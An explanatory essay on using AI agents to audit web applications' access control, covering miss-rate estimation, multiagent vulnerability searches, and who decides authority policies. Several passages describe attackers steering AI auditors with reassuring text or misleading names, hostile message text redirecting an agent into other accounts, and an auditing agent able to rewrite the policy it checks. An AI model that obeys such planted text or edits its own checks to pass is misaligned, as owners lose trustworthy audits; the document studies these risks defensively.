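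By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never sending Ben's invoice to Ana. The theorem covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a route could run any computation and then return Ben's invoice to anyone who asked. The route would leak the invoice only if the computation ended. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any computation ends, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

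The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. Useful checkers give up one of these properties. A solver for cloud permissions handles only policies, which contain no loops. FLINT handles ordinary code but leaves some accesses for a person to decide, and its guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions. Neither theorem prevents somebody from proving that a particular route is safe. In practice, an agent is much more likely to miss a flaw because it skipped a file or misunderstood the policy than because the question was undecidable.

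### Measuring the miss rate with planted defects

Few applications come with a proof, so the owner usually has to estimate how much the auditor misses. One way is to plant known defects in a copy of the application and count how many the auditor finds. If it finds all 30 of 30 planted defects, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still nearly 10%. An auditor with miss rate m has a (1 − m)³⁰ chance of finding all 30, which drops to 5% when m is 9.5%.

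| Planted defects | Found | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 27 | 10% | 24% |
| 60 | 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to defects like the planted ones. If an experimenter deletes the ownership check from one route, that route looks different from its neighbours, so the gap is easy to spot. Comparing routes would not reveal a flaw that the developers repeated on all of them.

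The miss rate determines how far an empty report should change the owner's mind. Suppose that half of all applications like this one contain a single flaw and the other half contain none. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a flaw is present after an empty report is:

| Share of flaws that the auditor finds | Chance of a flaw before the audit | Chance after an empty report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
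| 63% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

The top two rows use the recall that Duarte and colleagues measured for their unstructured agent and for ABSENTIA. An empty report from the unstructured agent would be almost worthless, even though most of the agent's findings were correct.

### Comparing two auditors

The overlap between two auditors' findings gives another estimate of how many defects were missed, without planting any. Suppose one auditor finds 40 defects, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's 40. If it also found half of all defects, the total is 60 (40 × 30 / 20). Together the two auditors found 50, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

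The estimate is right only if the auditors miss defects independently. Suppose the application really has 100 defects, 40 of which neither auditor can recognise. Among the other 60, the auditors could easily produce the same lists of 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The formula would still give 60, and the owner would expect 10 more defects when 50 remain. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same code, may well fail to recognise the same defects. If the auditors instead search different parts of the code, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

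An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates both problems. It compared two ways of using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. In the first, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the second, 45 agents, each with its own machine, shared a forum, chose where to look, and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which of the group's findings were new and valid.

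| | Independent agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Text processed, in tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Where they searched | Assigned parts of each project's core code | Anywhere |

Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both lists. With these numbers, the formula gives an estimated total of about 466. But roughly half of the coordinated agents' findings were in code outside the core, which the independent agents had not been told to search. Counting only the findings in the core code lowers the estimate to about 233. Even that figure is doubtful, because both groups ran on the same model and the coordinated agents searched where they expected flaws to be easiest to find.

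Much of the coordinated group's advantage in the experiment came from a larger budget and from searching code that the other group's instructions excluded. Within the core code, Anthropic found that the two methods needed similar amounts of text per vulnerability. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where to search than about teamwork. If an audit finds nothing, another search that covers different code may find a good deal more.

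Anthropic also found that copies of a model make similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". If one copy overlooks a flaw, many of the others probably will too, so ten copies that find nothing provide weaker evidence than ten independent audits would.

Discussion between agents doesn't reliably help. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the evidence for the right one was split among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. A team of auditing agents could lose a real finding in the same way if only one of them has read the file that proves it.

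### What happens when the same agent looks again

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports an early test of how much agents' findings vary. The company published the results in September 2025, after running the two coding agents on 11 large open-source applications written in Python. Claude Code used Sonnet 4 and Codex used o4-mini, both long since superseded. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand:

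| Type of flaw | Claude Code, real findings | Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's records, as in the invoice flaw | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassing authentication or authorization | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server send requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
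| Running an attacker's script in a user's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

The researchers then searched three applications for flaws like the invoice one, repeating the search three times on each. The findings differed every time. On one application, identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that the agents lost details when they compressed what they had read to make room for more, but did not test this explanation. The test could not measure how many flaws the agents missed.

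One part of the test shows how misleading a nearly empty report can be. The researchers also tried a general security-review command that Anthropic had just added to Claude Code. Across three whole applications, it reported only one flaw, which let a script run in the user's browser. Yet Claude Code had already found ten real flaws of the invoice kind in one of those applications when asked to look only for that kind. Anthropic designed the command for reviewing changes, so a whole application may have been an unfair test, but the application's owner could not have known this from the report.

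Later models also benefit from repetition. According to PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security code review, the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most of them. More runs also produce more findings to check, and they do not help with flaws that a system consistently misses. ABSENTIA, for example, missed two of eight flaws in all five of its runs.

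For such flaws, a more specific question may help more than another run. In *Needle in the haystack*, the security researcher devansh argues that an instruction to find all vulnerabilities invites a list of generic possibilities, because it doesn't specify what an attacker could do or what matters. He began his audit of Parse Server, a program that stores data for apps, with the project's past security notices, which suggested that its permission checks were often incomplete.

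Parse Server has a master key, which allows everything, and a read-only master key, which should never allow changes. The researcher asked a model how the code distinguished between the two. The model found several routes that checked for a master key but not whether it was read-only, and this one mistake accounted for three vulnerabilities. These are one person's successes, reported without a comparison or a count of failures, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

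### Names and context that change the verdict

An auditor's answer can also depend on text that doesn't affect what the program does. This matters because the people whose work is being audited may write that text, and some of them could be hostile.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far eight models' verdicts on the same code shifted when the accompanying text was reassuring or alarming. The average shift was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict on the code, and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning about the code's meaning were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Verdicts on missing permission checks are probably among the more susceptible.

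Alarming text alongside the code led the models to flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe code, often without identifying the real flaw, so it did not make them better auditors. In a simulated review system, an attacker who controlled the accompanying text could make a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected. Telling the model to ignore such text did not solve the problem. A safer design would withhold authors' names and earlier verdicts from the model until it has given its own verdict.

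Names inside the code also affect how models interpret it. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed functions and variables without changing what the programs did. Models generally did worse as names became less informative, and misleading names biased their answers towards the false meaning. Special prompts and further training did not remove the effect. The researchers tested older models on general tasks such as summarising code, so the effect may differ in size for a current security agent.

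A test of newer agents found a large effect on security work. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, used C and C++ programs with known memory flaws. An agent succeeded if it produced an input that triggered the flaw. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, after changes that left both the program's tested behaviour and the flaw intact:

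| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Reorganised as developers often do (average of 21 kinds of change) | 36.8% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |

In one networking library, the agent found a flaw in one version and missed it in the next, even though the developers had only moved a few lines into a separate function. Quadrupling the agent's budget didn't close the gap between original and reorganised code, and its success rate on the reorganised code levelled off at about 42%.

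Part of the fall may come from how the researchers chose the tests. They kept only flaws that this agent had already found in the original code, which favors the original over any altered version. As this selection effect would predict, reversing some of the changes, for instance by merging functions that developers had split, also lowered success. But average success across six combinations of model and scaffold still fell from 32.8% to 20.4%, and some of those agents were not used to choose the tests.

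Of the failed runs that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, 80% ended with an input that did not work, and in 20% the agent ran out of budget. A team that discards every finding whose attack fails would report nothing, even though the flaw was still there.

An owner can test for this weakness by having the agent audit a second copy of the code with neutral names and no comments. If the verdict on a route changes, a person should read that route's code. A conventional program that traces what the code does, such as FLINT's verifier, is harder to mislead with a reassuring name, though FLINT still relies on some function names to determine how much authority a check grants.

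### From the source code to the running system

Even a perfect audit of source code would not establish whether the running system is safe. In the model of Harrison and colleagues, whether a right can leak depends on both the commands and the initial table of rights. Source code corresponds to the commands, but the table is in the deployed system's database and cloud account, so the same code can be safe at one company and unsafe at another.

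The answer also depends on whom the owner trusts. A file's owner can always give away the right to read it, so almost every system would be unsafe under a literal test. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing reliable people from the table before running the test. Only the owner can decide who counts as reliable, and an administrator whose account has been stolen no longer does.

Settings can switch off a check that an auditor has correctly found in the code. Parse Server lets people log in through other services, which issue tokens to prove who they are. It should check that each token was issued for the application receiving it, but devansh found that it silently skipped this check when the configuration was incomplete. An auditor who assumed a complete configuration would have reported no problem with this way of logging in.

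To extend a conclusion from the source to the deployed system, the auditor has to compare the two:

| What may differ | How to check |
|---|---|
| The version of the code | Match the running build to the audited version |
| Libraries | List the versions that are actually installed |
| Settings | Export them from the running system, including default values |
| Roles and permissions | Export the current assignments from the database and the cloud account |
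| Servers in front of the application | Send test requests from outside, along the path that users take |
| Routes and tools | Compare the audited list with what the system accepts |

Sending requests to the running system gives the most direct evidence, but only about the accounts and records that the tester tries. Monitoring has gaps too. The security tool harden-runner records the network connections that automated build jobs make, so a team can see whether a job is sending data out. devansh found that the tool's recording mode did not monitor several system calls that can send data, so a job could have sent out secrets and left an empty log.

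All of these comparisons describe the system on one day. A new version of the code usually prompts another audit, but a changed setting or a newly assigned role often doesn't, and either can open a route that the auditor had correctly found to be closed.

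## Decisions about authority that people still have to make

An auditor can find out whether a support worker can open a customer's private message by reading the code and settings, or by trying it from a support account. But only somebody entitled to decide for the organisation can settle whether the support worker should be able to open it.

### A support tool that lets staff act as a customer

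Suppose Ana and Ben use an online marketplace where customers trade and message each other, and Dana works on its support team. When Ana reports a problem that Dana cannot reproduce, Dana presses a button labelled "act as customer". The application then opens a session in which it treats Dana as Ana.

This button changes the effect of every other check in the application. A route may correctly show messages only to the customers who sent or received them, but during the session the application treats Dana as Ana, so Dana passes the check. An auditor who looked only at the message route would find nothing wrong.

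An agent with the source code, a test copy, and exports of the roles and logs could establish a good deal about this tool. The middle column shows what it might report:

| Matter | What the agent establishes | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The button works for any customer, with or without an open support case | Which problems justify acting as a customer |
| Consent | The application neither asks Ana nor tells her afterwards | Whether Ana must agree first or only receive a notice |
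| Limits | A session lasts eight hours and allows everything Ana can do, including changing her password | How long a session may last, and which actions and data are off limits |
| Logging | The log shows that Dana opened the session, but records what she did in it under Ana's name | What the log must record, who reads it and how long the company keeps it |
| Misuse | Forty accounts have the support role | Who investigates a complaint and who answers to the customer |

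Ben wrote some of the messages in Ana's account, and he has not consented to anything. The owner has to decide whether Ana's consent is enough, though a law or contract may limit the choice.

The log also doesn't show which of the two women changed the delivery address if Ana is using her account at the same time. An agent can point this out and suggest recording both names, but a person has to decide whether to pay someone to read the log.

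Each decision gives the agent something new to check. If the owner limits sessions to 30 minutes and forbids access to messages, the agent can test whether the application enforces both rules.

### Whether the behaviour is intended

A developer may respond to a finding by saying that the system is supposed to work that way. Peter Stöckli of GitHub gave Help Net Security the example of a library method that executes commands, which may be the library's purpose. The method is a vulnerability if it executes commands as an unintended side effect, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

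GitHub describes applications whose intended function can look like a vulnerability. A reverse proxy is meant to pass requests on to other servers, so a scanner's warning that it makes requests for outsiders is often just a description of normal behavior. Some build services run any code they receive, which is generally a flaw only if that code escapes from its sandbox. GitHub found that its models usually judged such cases well.

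A proxy's documentation makes its purpose obvious. The support tool's purpose is less clear, because the button's label shows that someone wanted staff to enter customers' accounts, but not that anyone wanted them to change passwords. The developer may have reused the ordinary customer session because it was the least work. So when a team says a finding is by design, the auditor should ask which part of the design someone chose, and who chose it.

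Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of Theori, told Help Net Security that models struggle with flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources. Recognising one requires knowing how many requests per second the system is meant to handle, and that number is often missing from the code.

### Which attackers count

An agent will reasonably pass over the support tool if all employees are trusted in the marketplace's threat model, but the tool may be the most serious finding in the audit if the model includes a dishonest employee or an outsider with an employee's stolen password.

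GitHub's models had the most trouble with desktop applications, because it is often unclear whether to trust the other programs on the user's computer. An application that keeps a password in a file those programs can read has a flaw only if one of them might be hostile.

At Mandiant, a person reviews the threat model before the search, according to Help Net Security. The threat model also marks code that later agents should skip, such as test folders. The review is a good use of a person's time because no later agent will look in a folder that the threat model excludes.

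Approval can also become a formality. Stöckli says his team does not often discard what its agent produces at this stage, though the team sometimes adds information. This may be because the drafts are good or because people accept plausible drafts too readily, and he gives no figures that would show which. Google Cloud says manual threat modelling used to be a bottleneck, and its engineering teams now send product launches through an agent-based review.

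### Who can accept a risk

An owner may know that a flaw is real and choose not to fix it. GitHub's researchers first set aside low-impact findings by hand, then added a step that had a model do it. The model filtered out about half of the minor findings, but it also dismissed as minor a couple of borderline flaws that the researchers had thought worth reporting.

The researchers were choosing what to report, a much smaller decision than accepting a risk on behalf of an application's users. According to SecurityBrief US, Google's guidance is for an engineer to assess whether attackers can reach a proven flaw, what harm it could do and whether it matters in the wider threat model. That assessment is useful to whoever accepts the risk, but the engineer may not be the right person to accept it.

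An access decision can depend on who makes it. *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) observes that decision-makers lean towards business or security interests, depending on their perspective and circumstances. A head of support who has to close cases quickly may accept more risk from the "act as customer" button than a colleague who handles privacy complaints. The record of a decision should therefore name the person who accepted the risk, give the reason and set a review date.

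### How far a user's authority passes to an agent

Now suppose that Dana asks an AI agent to find out why Ana's parcel is late. The company could give the agent its authority in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It uses Dana's login | Everything Dana can do, including acting as any customer | Hostile text in a message could steer it into other accounts |
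| It has its own account | Whatever that account allows, whoever asks | Dana could use it to do things that she may not do herself |
| It receives permissions for this task | Only what both Dana's role and the task allow | Somebody has to set the limits of the task correctly |

The second row is Hardy's confused deputy again. The last row avoids it with a simple condition, where r is anything the agent might act on:

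allowed(agent, r) = permitted(Dana, r) and needed(task, r)

The agent can then read Ana's delivery record but can't issue a refund, even though Dana can. Software can enforce this condition once somebody supplies both parts. The owner may also want to withhold some powers from agents entirely, even when a task needs them. A manager's approval of a refund, for instance, adds little protection if the manager's agent gives it automatically. Ana may also have agreed to let a support worker look at her account without agreeing to let a language model read it.

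A model could instead try to predict what the person would allow. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, using smartphone permissions such as an app's request to use the camera. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people, who each also wrote a short statement of their attitude to privacy. Six models made the same decisions without the statements, and two of the six also made the decisions with each person's statement.

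The models matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of the requests but were much less accurate about individuals. GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of people's own decisions when it wasn't given their statements and 70.4% when it was. The statement raised agreement by more than 50 percentage points for some people and lowered it by as much as 33 for others. Without a statement, one model agreed with one person only 27% of the time.

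The people's own answers were not a very good standard either. Six of the requests had no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app's purpose, yet people allowed them 45% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. People also saw the model's decision and its reasons in 611 cases where its decision had differed from theirs. They sided with the model in 49% of these cases and against it in 42%, and they were far more likely to accept a stricter decision than a looser one.

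Groschupp and colleagues suggest that a model should decide the clear cases and leave uncertain ones to the user. This works only if the model is more confident in clear cases than in uncertain ones. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people agreed with its choice, but GPT-4.1 did not. The phone's owner was also deciding about her own data, whereas Dana's agent would be deciding about Ana's. Even if the agent predicted perfectly what Dana would allow, Dana might not be entitled to allow it.

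### Who may change the policy

A company that has made these decisions still has to control who can change them. AWS's guidance on AI agents' permissions, *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, recommends an immediate alert whenever somebody changes those permissions. Otherwise, the security team may not discover an unauthorised change for weeks or months.

A program can detect a change, but AWS leaves it to people to judge whether the change was expected, whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work, and whether an agent's privileges still match its role in the business. AWS argues that companies need both automated and human review, because automation alone produces findings that nobody acts on and people alone review too rarely. It offers no measurements to support this, but it is right that an AWS account does not contain the company's plans.

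It also helps to separate the person who judges a policy from the person who edits it. *Reviewing an Access Policy as a Policy Reviewer*, from the software company Lumos, describes a procedure in which reviewers comment on a policy, its owner records their sign-off, and administrators make the changes. An auditing agent needs the same separation, because if it could edit the policy it compares with the code, it could remove any mismatch by rewriting the policy.

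### Whether a person has to decide at all

The best argument for involving people is that a policy inferred from the code reproduces what the code does, including its mistakes. If an agent concludes from a support tool's code that staff may read messages, the tool will pass every audit against that policy, even if that access was a mistake.

Another argument is that predicting the owner's answer does not give a model the owner's permission. Similarly, a clerk who correctly guesses that the manager would approve a refund still does not have the manager's approval.

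But an owner can delegate decisions, including to a rule. Under GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, when reviewers cannot verify that somebody should have access, they ask that person's manager. If they reach no agreement within seven days, GitLab removes the access without anyone having to decide the case. People at GitLab chose that deadline and are responsible for it. An owner could likewise authorise a model to refuse, or even grant, certain requests within stated limits. The argument from standing therefore shows that somebody must take responsibility for the arrangement, not that a person must decide every case.

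### How well people review access

Because regulators require it, many companies already have managers regularly confirm or revoke each of their staff's permissions, but the results are poor. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. In a real case they cite, reviewers revoked 1.2%.

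If both figures held for one company with 100,000 permissions, 22,800 would be excessive and the review would remove 1,200. Even if every permission removed was excessive, 21,600 excessive permissions, or about 95%, would remain. The comparison is rough because the estimate is expert opinion and the review figure comes from a single organisation, which may have had fewer excessive permissions to begin with.

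Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with known right answers. They gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictitious marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. After the review, on average, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were excessive. By the paper's averages, a typical participant left about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions in place and revoked about 9 of the 80 legitimate ones.

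The students had some advantages over a real manager, including a written description of what each team does and only 160 decisions to make. But they had never met the staff, whereas a manager may know that somebody changed jobs last month.

The experiment also tested whether a preselected answer changes what people do. A third of the participants found "accept" already selected for every permission, a third found "reject", and a third had to choose each time:

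| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions accepted | Excessive share of those that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting an answer saved time but didn't improve the decisions. People who started with "reject" preselected revoked more permissions, but too many of the extra ones were legitimate for this to help. With 34 people in each group, the small differences in the last column could easily be chance. One participant accepted everything and another rejected everything, both by keeping the preselected answers.

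Nobody will carefully review every permission in a large company, because it would take too long. The participants took an average of 22 minutes to make 160 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, reviewing 100,000 permissions would take about 230 hours. At a more careful two minutes each, it would take more than 3,300 hours.

These results are evidence against using people as a second scanner. They are weaker evidence against letting people set the policy, because the students applied a policy that somebody had already written. An agent could probably have done much of that work and left the reviewers with the cases the description did not cover.

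### What written rules leave to decide

A company can reduce the number of decisions by writing rules that software can check. With 40 support workers and 50,000 customers, the marketplace has two million worker-customer pairs. One rule could cover them all, such as allowing a support worker to act as a customer only while that customer has an open case assigned to the worker. The company then reviews the rule, and software applies it to each request.

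Lumos tells people reviewing such a rule to ask whether everyone it covers needs the access, whether the level of access exceeds what the job requires, and whether people should request some of it case by case. This takes far less work than confirming every permission, and it is the better method for routine access.

The owner still has to decide who may open and assign cases, because if Dana can open a case for Ana and assign it to herself, she can satisfy the rule whenever she likes. The rule will also need exceptions, such as for a fraud alert at night when nobody is on duty to assign a case. And a mistake in the rule affects every customer at once, rather than only what a single permission covers.

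Vatsa and colleagues describe a related limit on having models write policies. Existing tools can turn an administrator's specification into a policy without a language model if the specification is complete and unambiguous. An ambiguous specification gives no definite standard for checking the model's policy, so it has to go back to someone who can resolve the ambiguity, however capable the model is.

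A short rule can also be hard to read. Vatsa and colleagues showed 41 people a cloud policy in which several narrow statements surrounded one that gave access to every storage bucket in the account. Only 61% correctly listed everything the policy allowed when they read the raw text, but all of them did with an exact summary of its effect. Everyone saw the raw policy first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

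### Putting a question to an owner

An agent that asks "Is the support role configured correctly?" hands the whole investigation to the owner. A good question does the investigation first and leaves only the decision. For the support tool, it might look like this:

| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Observed permission | Any of 40 support workers can act as any customer for eight hours, read private messages and change the password. |
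| Evidence | The route checks only for the support role. On a test copy, a support account opened a test customer's messages. Staff opened 412 sessions in the last 90 days, 61 of them for customers with no open case. |
| Consequence | A dishonest worker, or somebody with a stolen staff password, could read any customer's messages. The log would attribute this to the customer. |
| Choice A | Leave the tool as it is and accept this risk. |
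| Choice B | Require an open case, and block messages and password changes. Staff could no longer investigate complaints about messages. |
| Choice C | Also require the customer's agreement each time. Staff could not help customers who are locked out of their accounts. |

The evidence includes how staff use the tool because the 61 sessions could be abuse or a legitimate habit that nobody wrote down. The owner may know which, or whom to ask. Each option is also listed with its drawbacks, since an owner who sees only the danger may pick the strictest one and discover later that support has stopped working.

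*To authorize or not authorize* (2014), an interview study of access reviews, found that reviewers have to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. The same research group built an interface that supplies this context, and LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap* reports that it made reviews more efficient in most of the scenarios tested.

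The agent should present any recommendation separately from the evidence. In the phone study, about half of the people who had disagreed with a model adopted its decision after reading its reasons. Some had probably learned something about the app, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation. An owner who reads the evidence first is more likely to notice when it doesn't support the recommendation.

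Asking owners to write down their reasons can help the next reviewer understand their decisions. Okta's *Review access*, the documentation for a commercial review tool, advises reviewers to add a business justification whether they approve or revoke access. But when one specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues required a note with every decision, one reviewer filled each box with question marks. An auditor could ask for reasons only where a decision leaves a serious risk in place, so that owners have few enough to write properly.

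The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the owner does not reply. GitLab doesn't wait for its deadline if the risk is too high, and people who lose access they still need can apply again. For the marketplace, removing access by default would switch off the support tool while customers wait for help. The owner might prefer a temporary limit, such as allowing sessions only for open cases until somebody answers.
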